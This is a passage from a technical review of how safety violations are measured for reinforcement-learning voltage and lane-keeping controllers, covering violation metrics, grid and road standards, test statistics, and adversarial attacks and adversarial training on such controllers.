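The two safety measures that Wang and colleagues report for MAPDN count steps and buses in breach, but not the size of the breaches. Qu, Ma and Wu (2024), in *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control*, trained controllers on MAPDN and added measures of size. For high voltages they calculate

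(1/T) · Σₜ maxᵢ max(vᵢ,ₜ − 1.05, 0)

where T is the number of steps and vᵢ,ₜ is the voltage at bus i in step t. The formula takes the highest voltage in each step, works out how far it is above 1.05 p.u., and averages the result over the episode. A matching formula covers voltages below 0.95.

Of the size measures on the 322-bus network, the low-voltage score was close to zero for every method, while the high-voltage scores differed. The remaining voltage problems therefore came mainly from solar power rather than evening demand, and neither count could show this.

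The choice of measure also affects training. When Qu and colleagues used a safety cost of 1 for any step with a breach and 0 otherwise, their controllers learned to keep every bus within limits on the 33-bus network but not on the two larger ones. That cost stays at 1 even if a controller halves the number of buses in breach. The best overall results came from a cost with an intermediate value of 0.5 for steps in which at least 90% of buses, but not all, were within limits.

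Similar labels can stand for different measures even within one benchmark. In PowerZooJax's 33-bus task, Pan and colleagues report 0.207 voltage violations per step with no controller. This is the average number of buses outside the voltage band at each step, which adds up to about ten bus-steps a day. In one test of the 141-bus task, they report a violation rate of 0.182, which is the share of steps with a breach.

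A count can also understate an improvement. In the task of scheduling 54 generators, the constrained controller cut the rate of line overloads by a factor of six, but it cut their total size by a factor of about 140, from an average of 248 per episode to 1.8. For this task, Pan and colleagues required that no violation occur at any step, which is stricter than a limit on the average. No method met this requirement, and even the rule that keeps every generator running had an overload rate of 3.5%.

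### Equal counts, unequal danger

Two lane-keeping controllers each drive 100 episodes of ten seconds, with 20 steps a second. The first leaves its lane once in each of ten episodes, for 0.2 seconds each time. The second leaves its lane once in all 100 episodes, for two seconds, so both controllers spend 40 steps outside the lane.

If a car accelerates back towards its lane at a constant rate a and returns after T seconds, the furthest it gets past the line is a·T²/8. If a is 2 m/s², a departure of 0.2 seconds takes the car 1 centimetre over the line, and a departure of 2 seconds takes it 1 metre over.

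| Measure | Ten short departures | One long departure |
|---|---|---|
| Steps outside the lane | 40 | 40 |
| Share of all steps | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Episodes with any departure | 10 | 1 |
| Episodes with more than 10 steps outside | 0 | 1 |
| Longest departure | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Furthest distance past the line | 1 cm | 1 m |

If lanes are 3.5 metres wide, a 1.8-metre-wide car in the centre of the next lane is 0.85 metres from the lane line. The second controller would hit that car, while the first would miss it by more than 80 centimetres. Yet the two controllers have the same step count, and the first has ten times as many episodes with a departure.

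The same can happen with voltage. Suppose one controller lets one bus reach 1.051 p.u. for a single three-minute step on each of ten days. Another lets one bus stay at 1.15 p.u. for ten steps in a row, or half an hour. Both controllers have ten steps and ten bus-steps in breach, but the first controller's breaches are smaller than the error of a typical utility voltage meter, while the second's could damage customers' equipment.

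Adding up the sizes of the breaches distinguishes these two controllers, which have totals of 0.01 and 1.0. But a bus that spends 50 hours at 1.051 p.u. also reaches a total of 1.0, so a reader needs the largest breach as well as the total.

### When an attack ends the run early

A run that ends early has fewer steps in which violations can occur. In their study of black-box attacks, Fan and colleagues attacked the drone in the Drone-Circle task, where each step beyond a boundary incurs a safety cost. The cost averaged 54.8 per episode with a perturbation budget of 0.05, but only 43.2 with a budget of 0.1.

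From the smallest budget, 0.01, to the largest, 0.20, the drone's cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of runs that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. Shorter runs have fewer steps over which to accumulate cost, so someone who ranked the attacks by total cost could wrongly conclude that the drone coped better with large falsifications than with moderate ones.

Fan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the termination rate, which is the share of runs that end early, together with the per-step violation rate:

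Σ Cᵢ / Σ Tᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the safety cost of episode i and Tᵢ is the number of steps before it ended. This formula pools the steps of all episodes, so longer episodes count for more. Suppose one episode lasts 300 steps without breaking the limit, and another breaks it in all ten of its steps before crashing. The pooled rate is 10/310, or about 3%, while the average of the two episodes' rates is 50%.

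The per-step rate can also miss a failure completely. In Fan and colleagues' MetaDrive task, the safety cost counts only speeding, so a car that drives off the road at 8 km/h has a total cost and a per-step rate of zero. The failure shows up only in the termination rate or a separate count of road departures.

For their physical robot car, Fan and colleagues instead counted every step remaining after the car left the track as a violation. Under their main attack, the median run lasted 93 of 300 steps. A car that leaves the track at that point scores at least 69%, even if it broke no other limit. This rule prevents an early exit from improving the score, but a reader can't tell from the score alone how much of it comes from leaving the track rather than from speeding or sharp turns.

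The robot's score without an attack was already 9%, partly because the researchers set the maximum turning rate at the 95th percentile of the unattacked controller's behaviour. By definition, about one step in twenty exceeds that limit.

### A test that idle devices can pass

PowerZooJax's 141-bus task, which has twelve batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads, shows why a low violation count should be compared with a baseline. Pan and colleagues compared three learned methods with two conventional options, leaving the devices idle and using droop control. The main learned method was independent PPO, which here trains one neural network for each type of device. They ran 30 simulated one-day test episodes for each of five random seeds.

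With ordinary limits and demand, four of the five methods had no voltage breaches, including independent PPO and the method that left every device idle. The fifth, a constrained variant of independent PPO, averaged 0.0067 breach steps per episode, or one half-hour in 150 simulated days. Without the idle method for comparison, independent PPO's perfect score would have looked like an achievement.

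They then narrowed the permitted band from 0.94–1.06 p.u. to 0.96–1.04:

| Method | Breach steps per episode, ordinary limits | Breach steps per episode, tightened limits | Reduction from no control, tightened limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 8.73 | – |
| Independent PPO, constrained variant | 0.0067 | 7.94 | 9% |
| Droop control | 0 | 5.97 | 32% |
| Independent PPO | 0 | 4.91 | 44% |

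Independent PPO performs best, but the size of its advantage depends on the baseline. It has 44% fewer steps with a breach than leaving the devices idle, and only 18% fewer than droop control. It still breaches the tighter limits in about 10% of the half-hour steps.

Narrowing the band changed only the scoring, so the controllers' task was no harder, and the devices' actions and the line losses stayed the same. The 8.73 steps are therefore mostly those in which the lowest voltage on the network was between 0.94 and 0.96 p.u. This count is a useful measure of safety margin, but it does not show how the controllers would respond to false readings or a damaged network. In a separate test with higher demand and the ordinary limits, the methods ranked in the same order, with 0.23 to 0.93 breach steps per episode.

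In this task's tests, the voltage never rose above 1.000 p.u., the value at the substation, even when the researchers doubled the solar capacity. Having no violations in this task is therefore little evidence that a controller can correct the midday voltage rise that solar inverters usually have to handle.

The constrained variant may have done poorly because its safety cost was almost always zero, which gave it little to learn from. Doubling the penalty for breaches in ordinary independent PPO also made no difference, with 4.91 breach steps either way. Independent PPO probably did better because it was rewarded for low line losses. It reduced losses by coordinating reactive power, which also lifts low voltages. The constrained variant used its devices less, and its losses were about the same as with no control.

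A violation count also leaves out what the controller did to avoid violations. In the 33-bus task, PPO reduced violations from about ten bus-steps a day to roughly one every two months. It also cut off about 17 MWh of customer demand a day, while line losses fell by only about 1 MWh. Neither the reward nor the safety cost in this task includes this lost demand.

### Limits in grid standards and road tests

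A voltage benchmark normally counts a violation as soon as the calculated voltage passes a limit, but grid standards also take into account how long a deviation lasts or how often it happens.

The American voltage standard is ANSI C84.1, currently published as NEMA's *Electric Power Systems and Equipment* (2020). PacifiCorp's handbook page *Voltage Level and Range* (2024) explains the standard's two ranges. For a customer with a 120-volt supply, Range A runs from 114 to 126 volts, or 0.95 to 1.05 p.u., and Range B runs from 110 to 127 volts, or about 0.917 to 1.058 p.u. Both apply only to sustained voltages, so a brief dip when a motor starts doesn't count. Voltages outside Range A should be "infrequent", and those that reach into Range B should be limited in extent, frequency and duration. The handbook gives no numerical limits for these.

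On lines between 2.4 and 34.5 kilovolts, the lower limit of Range A is stricter, at 0.975 p.u. MAPDN's 33-bus and 141-bus networks operate at about 12.5 kilovolts, so a bus at 0.96 p.u. is safe according to the benchmark but outside Range A. *Voltage Thresholds for Distribution Planning* (2017), from the American electricity research institute EPRI, explains that planners usually keep these lines within a tighter range than customers need, because the voltage changes again on its way through the local transformer and wiring.

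The European standard, EN 50160, explicitly limits how much of the time the voltage may be outside a given range. According to Schneider Electric's *Supply voltage variations*, the 2010 edition requires at least 95% of the ten-minute average voltages in a week to be within 10% of nominal, and all of them to be between 15% below and 10% above it. A week has 1,008 ten-minute intervals, so the average can be between 0.85 and 0.90 p.u. in up to 50 of them, or more than eight hours. A single average above 1.10 p.u. is a failure.

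The same voltage can therefore pass one test and fail another:

| Voltage at one customer | MAPDN's limits | ANSI C84.1, 120-volt supply | EN 50160 (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.06 p.u. all week | Violation in every step | Outside Range B | Pass |
| 0.88 p.u. for eight hours, otherwise normal | 160 steps in breach | Outside Range B | Pass |
| 1.15 p.u. for half an hour, otherwise normal | 10 steps in breach | Outside Range B | Fail |

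MAPDN's count is sixteen times as high for the eight hours of low voltage as for the half-hour at 1.15 p.u., although EN 50160 permits the low voltage and forbids the high voltage. The standard has changed since 2010, and BSI, the British standards body, now publishes a 2022 edition with a 2024 amendment. The standard covers only normal operating conditions, according to BSI's description of its scope, so it may not apply to a network under attack.

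The standards are also imperfect. EPRI notes that they were written mainly with low voltage in mind, when utilities had little information about the voltage at each customer. Smart meters now record the size, duration and frequency of deviations, but most standards make little use of these data, and planners may not know which deviations need action.

Road tests of lane keeping also allow some margin. In the early 2020s, the European safety programme Euro NCAP tested cars travelling at 72 km/h and drifting towards a lane line at 0.2 to 0.5 metres per second. A car passed if its wheel went no more than 0.3 metres past the line. By that limit, all ten of the 1-centimetre departures in the earlier example would pass and the 1-metre departure would fail. The US government's long-standing test of lane-departure warnings uses a similar distance and requires a system to succeed in only 20 of 30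 trials. Both tests involve a staged drift towards a clear line, without an attacker, so passing either is not evidence of robustness to false measurements.

### How much a clean test rules out

A controller that never fails in a test can still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails in a share p of episodes, and the episodes are independent, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit of the failure rate at 95% confidence:

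p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3%. A controller that leaves its lane in 3% of episodes would still pass a 100-episode test without a failure about one time in twenty. Lowering the limit to one failure in 10,000 episodes would take about 30,000 failure-free episodes.

Small tests rule out very little. Fan and colleagues' robot car stayed on the track in all five runs with random noise, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%. (The 3/n rule is too rough for so few runs, so this figure comes from the exact formula.)

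Small differences between controllers are just as uncertain. A controller that fails in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of no failures in a 100-episode test and a 26% chance of two or more. If a paper ranks one controller above another because it had no failures instead of two, the difference may be due to chance.

The episodes also have to be independent and come from the same controller. Independent PPO's 150 clean days on PowerZooJax would give a limit of 2%, but they come from five separately trained sets of controllers. Each set was tested on only 30 days, so its limit is close to 10%. Counting the 7,200 half-hour steps as separate trials would be a bigger mistake, because demand and voltage at noon are usually much the same as at 11:30.

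Fast simulation helps only up to a point. At the speed Pan and colleagues report, PowerZooJax could simulate three million days in about six minutes. If every day were new and free of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be one in a million days. But the simulator takes demand and sunshine from a limited set of past records, and rerunning a day adds no evidence about weather or demand outside those records.

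### Why attacked episodes give no accident rate

The 3/n rule estimates how often a controller fails under the conditions of the test. When the test includes an attacker, the result is the probability of a violation given that attack. The overall probability also depends on how often attacks happen:

P(violation) = P(attack) · P(violation | attack) + P(no attack) · P(violation | no attack)

Fan and colleagues' main attack made their robot car leave the track in 89% of runs. It would add less than one track departure per million drives if one drive in a million were attacked, but about 8,900 per million if one in a hundred were. Robustness tests don't estimate how often attacks happen, and past records are a poor guide because attackers choose their targets and change their methods.

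The probability under attack also applies only to the attack the researchers chose. A real attacker might be less capable, act only at certain moments or ignore the budget. Ordinary faults, such as a dirty camera or a broken voltage meter, cause errors that aren't chosen to do the most harm.

Finally, a violation does not necessarily cause an accident. A car that drifts a metre into the next lane causes a collision only if something is there, and a pure lane-keeping simulator has no other traffic. Whether a voltage of 1.07 p.u. damages equipment depends on the equipment and how long the voltage lasts. Estimating an accident rate requires records of real operation, such as miles driven in traffic, where dangerous and safe situations occur as often as they do in practice.

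## How badly do attacks hurt learned controllers, and does training against them help?

In simulation, an attacker who falsifies measurements can multiply a learned voltage controller's violations by eight, or make a learned driving controller crash in 99% of runs. Adversarial training, in which the controller learns while under attack, prevents much of this damage. But most studies test the controller against the same kind of attacker used in training, and controllers often do worse against a different kind.

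### Attacks on an unprotected voltage controller

The clearest figures for voltage control come from *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, by Sungjoo Chung and Ying Zhang. They added 20 solar systems to PowerGym's 123-bus network, and the controller sets the solar inverters along with PowerGym's usual devices. They split PowerGym's 15 load profiles into ten for training, two for evaluation and three for the final test, and scaled demand up or down by as much as 20%.

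Their controller is a double deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. The attacker can read the network and shift every voltage reading by up to 0.1 p.u. It looks for false readings that push the controller towards the action with the lowest estimate. Over 50 test days, the results for a controller with ordinary training were:

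| Measure | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward per day | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 |
| Total voltage violations | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Violations per step | 0.54 | 2.50 | 4.53 |
| Average fall in the estimated value of the chosen action | – | 0.93 | 1.88 |

Fifty days contain 1,200 hourly steps, so the total must count each bus once for every step it spends outside the 5% band. Under PGD, about 4% of the 123 buses were out of range at any one time.

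FGSM is the stronger attack if ranked by lost reward, but PGD caused 81% more violations. Chung and Zhang explain that PGD refines its attack repeatedly, which steers the controller more precisely towards bad actions. Some of the reward lost under FGSM may also come from line losses and device movements, which PowerGym penalises along with voltage violations. Readers can't check this because the paper doesn't report how many device movements this controller made.

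### The training loop

Adversarial training alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the controller fixed and find an attack that harms it.
2. Train the controller on data that include this attack.

The loop then repeats, because the changed controller has different weaknesses. With FGSM or PGD, the first step is a calculation on the current network. If the attacker is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, training alternates between the attacker and the controller.

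Chung and Zhang let ordinary training run for the first 1,000 of 9,000 episodes, because strong attacks at the start can make learning unstable. After that, they applied the attack with a probability of one half. A Q-network learns by moving its estimate for an action towards

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next set of measurements and a′ is the best action for those measurements. In an attacked update, the training algorithm replaces s′ with a falsified version. The controller therefore learns to prefer actions after which it can still do well if its next readings are false.

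*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019; first presented in 2018), an early driving study, shows how the training loop can go wrong. The study trained controllers for lane keeping and lane changing on a straight, empty, three-lane road. The attacker could alter the steering by up to 4 degrees and the acceleration by up to 0.6 m/s², each a fifth of the maximum. In each iteration, the controller learned for five updates, then the attacker learned for five.

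At first the game was zero-sum, so the attacker gained exactly what the controller lost. The attacker learned to apply the largest disturbance nearly all the time. Some controllers became too cautious, some never recovered from their early failures, and some adapted so closely to constant full-strength disturbances that they handled other disturbances badly.

Ma and colleagues gave the attacker a bonus for staying below the maximum disturbance, so that it would attack a weak controller gently and a better one harder. They also trained each side against the average of its opponent's past behaviour instead of the latest version. The controller trained with both changes never left the road under a newly trained attacker, while the ordinary controller failed more and more often as that attacker improved. But most of the other adversarially trained versions had lower rewards and more failures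 than the ordinary controller.

The comparison was not entirely even, because Ma and colleagues matched the methods by training time, and much of that time went to the attacker. If their batch sizes count time steps, as is usual, the adversarially trained controllers learned from about 8 million steps after their common starting point and the ordinary one from 40 million. Their failure count is also a poor measure of lane keeping, because a run failed only when the car left the road. A car in the middle lane could drift across the entire next lane without failing.

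### The voltage controllers after training

Chung and Zhang trained one controller against FGSM and another against PGD, then tested each against both attacks:

| Measure | Trained against FGSM, tested against FGSM | Trained against FGSM, tested against PGD | Trained against PGD, tested against FGSM | Trained against PGD, tested against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations under attack | 0 | 257 | 0 | 0 |
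| Device switches per step under attack | 7.58 | 7.18 | 8.69 | 6.24 |
| Reward under attack | −9.43 | −10.35 | −9.16 | −8.49 |
| Reward without attack | −6.88 | −6.88 | −6.73 | −6.73 |

Training against PGD removed all 5,437 violations and also protected the controller against FGSM. Training against FGSM removed all but 257 of the violations under PGD. The controller trained against PGD used its devices about 40% more heavily under FGSM than under PGD, so it stayed safe partly by putting more wear on the equipment.

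Testing a PGD-trained controller against FGSM is a mild test, because both attacks follow the same gradient towards the same bad action and PGD is more thorough. The budget and the number of PGD steps were also the same in training and testing. Chung and Zhang did not try a larger budget or an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, the type that did the most damage in the HalfCheetah tests. The results don't show whether the zeros would hold against such an attacker.

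The unprotected controller is also a weak baseline. Even without an attack, it had the lowest reward of the three, and it learned more slowly. It had 650 violations without an attack, on a network that PowerGym's designers judged the least prone to voltage breaches of the four they offer, although the added solar systems may have made the network harder to control. Chung and Zhang suggest that attacks during training made the controllers explore more widely. If so, part of the fall from 5,437 violations to zero comes from generally better learning, and a well-trained ordinary controller might have been hurt less by the attacks. Chung and Zhang don't report how many violations the protected controllers had without an attack.

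It is also unclear how the protected controllers stayed within limits. An error of 0.1 p.u. can make a high voltage and a low one look the same. The attack does not alter the device positions or battery charge, so the controllers may have learned to rely on those, or to choose settings that are safe for almost any demand in the data. Either strategy would be useful, but a simple schedule of fixed settings might then work as well. The study includes neither such a schedule nor droop control. On PowerZooJax, idle devices got a perfect score on a violation test.

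The zero-violation results come from one trained controller of each kind, tested on 50 days based on only three load profiles. Even if those days were independent, the results would be compatible with violations on up to 6% of days.

### Other evidence from power systems

There is little independent evidence on voltage control, and it is hard to combine. Chung and Zhang describe five earlier defences that use reinforcement learning, but do not compare their own with any of them. Among the five, Yang, Liu and Wu (2024) trained inverter controllers to act similarly on true and falsified readings. Chen, Cai and Meliopoulos (2025) trained a controller on the worst cases within the predicted ranges of demand and solar output. Wang and Pal (2023) set a learned defender against an attacker that changes the droop settings of inverters in a small network. These studies differ in what the attacker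 can alter, so ranking their scores would mean little. Chung and Zhang also object that most earlier studies of learned voltage control tested random disturbances or attackers who could not read the network.

A study of a battery controller offers some evidence that training against one attack can protect against another. Broda-Milian and colleagues used alternating training with a learned attacker, then attacked the controller with their own gradient method, and report that the training was an effective defence. They also found that, with the same learning algorithm, attacks harmed a controller that chose from a fixed list of charging levels only about a quarter as much as one that could choose any level. This is probably because a small false reading always shifts a continuous output slightly, but changes a choice from a list only if it makes a different option rank highest. The study measures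 a building's electricity use, so it provides no direct evidence about voltage limits.

### Left turns across traffic

Two recent driving studies simulate the same task in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The controller must turn left across oncoming cars with no traffic light to stop them. It receives its own speed and heading and the positions and speeds of the six nearest vehicles. It sets only the acceleration and can't steer out of its lane, so the studies test its decisions about when to go, not its lane keeping.

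*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced IGCARL, a method in which the attacker earns reward only for collisions, while the controller earns reward for speed and loses it for collisions. The game is general-sum because merely slowing the car lowers the controller's reward without raising the attacker's. At each step, the attacker picks a target acceleration, then computes false readings that push the controller towards it.

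Training adds two constraints. The controller's actions on true readings must have a low collision risk, as estimated by the attacker's own network, and its actions on true and false readings must stay close together. Fan, Wei and colleagues tested each method in 200 episodes. The table shows the share of runs in which the car completed the turn without a collision:

| Training method | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
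|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (ordinary) | 100% | 41% | 4% | 1% |
| SAC with a collision constraint | 100% | 99% | 17% | 5% |
| DARRL (earlier adversarial training) | 99% | 97% | 57% | 68% |
| IGCARL | 100% | 96% | 75% | 87% |

Training with a safety constraint protected the controller well against the smallest attack but barely at all against the largest. The constraint had kept collisions down in ordinary traffic, where the readings were accurate.

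The attacked PPO controller crashed in 99% of runs but also drove faster, at 13.7 m/s instead of 13.1, so a score based on speed would have improved. TD3, another ordinary method, completed only 3% of its turns at a budget of 0.03 but crashed in 45% of runs, so in about half of them it neither crashed nor finished. Its collision rate alone would make it look much safer than PPO, which crashed in 97%.

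The paper's headline gain of "at least 27.9%" is relative. The absolute difference is 19 percentage points (87.17% versus 68.17%). At the smallest budget, IGCARL did slightly worse than DARRL and two methods without adversarial training. At a budget of 0.03, DARRL's results had a standard deviation of 23 points, larger than the gap between DARRL and IGCARL.

Both IGCARL and DARRL did better at an attack budget of 0.05 than at 0.03. The larger budget allows every attack the smaller one does, so a controller's true worst case can't improve as the budget grows. Either the attacker missed the strongest attacks at 0.05, or the researchers tested differently trained controllers at each budget. In both cases, 87% is an unreliable estimate of worst-case performance at 0.05.

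IGCARL also trained against the kind of attacker used in this test, and DARRL did not. Fan, Wei and colleagues tried random and gradient-based disturbances too, but measured only how much these changed the acceleration. That measure may not predict how well a controller performs against a learned attacker. TD3's actions changed the least among the older methods under small gradient-based disturbances, yet it completed only 5% of turns against the learned attacker at the largest budget.

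### Five well-timed attacks

An overlapping group of researchers then limited the attacker to five steps out of a maximum of 30, on the argument that danger on the road is concentrated in a few moments. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, the attacker learns when to act as well as what to falsify. Attacked steps are now rare in the training data, so the researchers store them separately and draw half of each training batch from that store. They call the method criticality-aware training. They trained each method with five random seeds and ran 500 test episodes per seed:

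| Training method | Speed without attack | Collisions, no attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (ordinary) | 12.97 m/s | 0% | 82% | 87% | 90% |
| SAC with a collision constraint | 12.68 m/s | 4% | 32% | 51% | 61% |
| DARRL | 12.73 m/s | 18% | 52% | 58% | 65% |
| Criticality-aware training | 10.98 m/s | 0% | 4% | 4% | 39% |

Attacking PPO at five steps did nearly as much harm as attacking it at every step had done in the IGCARL study. Criticality-aware training prevented most of the collisions up to an attack budget of 0.05, but the collision rate then rose ninefold at 0.07, an increase that a test stopping at 0.05 would have missed.

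This paper's reported reduction of "at least 22.66%" is in percentage points, from 61.33% to 38.67% at the largest budget, so it can't be compared directly with IGCARL's 27.9%, which is a relative reduction. The paper also leaves IGCARL out of its comparison. Results for the shared baselines differ too. Without an attack, DARRL collided in 1.5% of runs in the first study and 18.3% in the second, on what appears to be the same task. Differences this large between two papers from one group make small gains hard to trust.

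The second study also compared its criticality-aware controller with a version trained under constant attack, this time attacking at every step. The criticality-aware controller's collision rate was 26.83% lower, but its success rate was also 6.5% lower. If both figures are percentage points, the share of runs that ended with neither a crash nor a completed turn was about 33 points higher. Stopping or creeping at an intersection may be safer than crashing, but these runs still failed to complete the turn.

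### Steering attacks on three kinds of driving system

Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to lane keeping in *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*. They attacked the steering of a car in the CARLA simulator as it overtook six slower vehicles on a motorway, and measured how far it strayed from its planned path. The task involves traffic as well as path tracking, since the attacker's aim was to cause a side collision.

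They compared three systems. A modular system plans a path and follows it with conventional feedback control. An end-to-end system uses a network trained by reinforcement learning to turn camera images directly into commands. The third, which they call feature-fused, also uses a learned network but gives it eight numbers from the other modules, such as the direction of the next point on the path. In 30 test runs without an attack, all three finished without a collision.

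The attacker acts only while the car is passing another vehicle, and adds up to ε to the steering adjustment. The car's software smooths its steering:

new command = 0.1 · (adjustment + δ) + 0.9 · previous command

where δ is the attacker's addition. One attacked step thus moves the command by only a tenth of δ. If the attacker repeats the same δ and the controller does not react, the shift after n steps is δ · (1 − 0.9ⁿ), or 65% of δ after one second. Smoothing protects the car from a single false command but not from a steady push.

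With the largest budget, an attacker with its own camera cut the end-to-end system's total reward by 84%, from 346 to 55. An attacker with only a motion sensor did somewhat less damage but would be much easier to hide in a car. Damage rose sharply between budgets of 0.25 and 0.75.

Wu, Lou and colleagues report that each architecture had its own weakness. The modular system handled small disturbances well but large ones badly. The end-to-end system withstood strong attacks better but followed the path less precisely in normal driving. The feature-fused system was stable until the attack budget passed a threshold, then deteriorated quickly. A ranking of the three would therefore depend on the attack budget used to compare them.

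Adversarial training reduced some of these weaknesses but overfitted to the attacks used in training. Wu, Lou and colleagues instead kept the conventional feedback controller and added a learned correction trained under attack. The correction switches on only when a detector finds that the car is not responding to its commands as expected, and it reduced deviation from the path under attack by up to 78%. This design depends on the detector, and a patient attacker may stay below its threshold.

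*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested attacks on driving systems submitted to the CARLA Leaderboard, a public driving competition, and found that software modules other than the learned models can affect whether an attack works. It recommends a standard leaderboard for such attacks, which driving research still lacks.

### Protection against the wrong attacker

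Xu, Yao and colleagues measured the carry-over problem. Their method, TCRL, trains a network to estimate the highest future safety cost that false readings within the budget could cause, and keeps that estimate below a limit, without training an attacker. It also restricts how strongly successive rewards depend on each other, to make them harder for an attacker to predict.

They tested it on four tasks with a simulated ball or car, from the same family as Car-Run. None is lane keeping or voltage control. One rival controller had trained against the maximum-cost attacker. The test used that attacker and a time-correlated one, among others. The table gives the average safety cost per episode, over ten random seeds:

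| Task | Attacker in the test | Trained against maximum cost | TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | Maximum cost | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Ball-Circle | Time-correlated | 25.3 | 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | Maximum cost | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Ball-Run | Time-correlated | 29.3 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | Maximum cost | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Car-Circle | Time-correlated | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Car-Run | Maximum cost | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Car-Run | Time-correlated | 0.4 | 0.2 |

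In every task, each controller has the lower cost against the attacker it was trained to resist. In the ball task, protection against the maximum-cost attacker carried over poorly. In the car task, it carried over almost completely, and the small differences in the time-correlated rows are within the variation between runs.

The paper's largest claimed improvement, a cost up to 190.77 times lower, compares TCRL on Car-Run with a controller trained only on random noise. TCRL's cost is 0.18, compared with 0.36 for the controller trained on maximum cost.

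TCRL's reward rose in all four tasks under the time-correlated attack, which is meant to lower the reward and raise the cost. On Car-Run, it rose from 760 to 900. Liu and colleagues showed that rising reward can signal danger, but here the cost stayed low, increasing by less than 4 per episode. Xu, Yao and colleagues attribute this to their controller's cautious behavior. Another possible explanation is that the attacker was poorly matched to this controller. Training a new attacker from scratch against the finished controller, as in *Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, would be a fairer test.

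### What the protection costs

Adversarial training often makes a controller perform worse when nobody is attacking. Without an attack, the criticality-aware controller drove 15% more slowly than PPO, and IGCARL drove about 4% more slowly. On Ball-Circle, training against the maximum-cost attacker cut the reward without an attack from 808 to 559, although some of the lost reward had come from breaking the safety limit. The protected voltage controllers, however, earned more reward without an attack.

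A cautious controller may also be safer for reasons unrelated to the attack. A car that approaches every junction at 11 m/s instead of 13 has more time to brake, whether or not its readings are correct. Neither left-turn study tests a simple rule-based controller that always drives slowly, so readers can't separate the effect of lower speed from that of learning to resist false readings.

Training a controller under too many attacks can make it less safe. The left-turn controllers trained under constant attack collided more often than the criticality-aware one, even when no attack altered their readings. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of unattacked driving in the training data.

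Training against attacks also takes more computation. Each PGD attack in the voltage study takes 20 gradient calculations, while an ordinary training update takes about one. With attacks in half of the updates, training needs roughly eleven times as many gradient calculations, though the power-flow simulation takes the same time as before. A learned attacker needs its own simulated episodes instead. This extra computation happens only during training, so the finished controller runs as fast as an unprotected one.

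### Filters that did more harm than the attacks

A less demanding approach is to leave the controller unchanged and filter its measurements. Mohan and colleagues tested seven such filters in RoAd-RL. They combined six controllers with four attack conditions (three attacks and no attack) and eight filter conditions (the seven filters and no filter), and ran 600 episodes of each of the 192 combinations. On their scale, 1 means no loss of reward.

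The best result for a filter was a modest gain on the spacecraft-landing task, where averaging the last three measurements raised a SAC controller's score under PGD from 0.59 to 0.75. Other filters made scores much worse on the same task. Under FGSM, a different controller scored 0.79 with no filter, −0.45 with a filter that clips unusual measurements, and −2.02 with an attack detector.

On highway-v0, the attacks barely affected the SAC controller, which scored about 1.00 without a filter. It scored between 0.15 and 0.17 with the detector, and only about 0.54 even with the three-measurement average, which Mohan and colleagues describe as consistently strong. Nearly all of this loss must therefore come from the filters.

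The detector replaces any measurement it flags as suspicious with the last one it accepted. If it flags a real change as an attack, the controller acts on old information. Averaging also delays information. At highway-v0's default of one decision a second, the average of three readings describes the traffic about one second ago. If the car is closing on another at 5 m/s, the gap reported to the controller is about 5 metres too long.

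The same averaging would delay a steering controller that acts 20 times a second by only 0.05 seconds, so the highway result does not rule out smoothing for lane keeping. It would delay a voltage controller that acts once an hour by a full hour. Mohan and colleagues tested neither case, and they did not train their controllers with the filters in place.

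## How should one headline result be read?

*Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, a March 2026 preprint by Sayed Mahbub Hasan Amiri, tests one training method on both lane keeping and voltage control. Earlier sections used some of its definitions and attack budgets. Its abstract reports up to 35% higher worst-case reward and over 80% fewer safety violations than strong baselines. Both figures depend on which baseline Amiri chose, and several other numbers in the preprint contradict each other. These faults in a single study are not evidence about the rest of the field.

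### How the method works

Amiri's method, RADAR, trains a controller against a learned attacker while limiting the average safety cost. The attacker is a neural network with a memory of its earlier changes. One round of training runs as follows:

1. The current controller and attacker run simulated episodes together.
2. The attacker learns from these episodes in two updates. It earns the negative of the controller's reward plus half the safety cost.
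3. The controller learns to maximise the reward minus a weighted safety cost, and the algorithm adjusts the weight to keep the average cost within a limit, d.

Amiri also tried five attacker updates per round, which made training unstable.

The controller has no memory and receives only the current measurements, so it cannot detect a drift, which shows only in a series of measurements. Amiri writes that training taught it to "recognize and compensate for slowly drifting perturbations", but it may just have learned to steer back harder when the car is off centre.

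### The two tasks

| | Lane keeping | Voltage control |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Offset, heading error, speed | Bus voltages, generator outputs, demand |
| Commands | Steering angle, up to 0.5 radians either way | Voltage settings of six generators, 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. |
| Attack | Adds up to 0.1 radians to the steering command, left or right | Shifts each voltage reading by up to 0.05 p.u. |
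| Episode | 200 steps of 0.05 seconds | 288 steps of five minutes |
| Reward per step | Minus the squared offset | Minus the squared voltage deviation |
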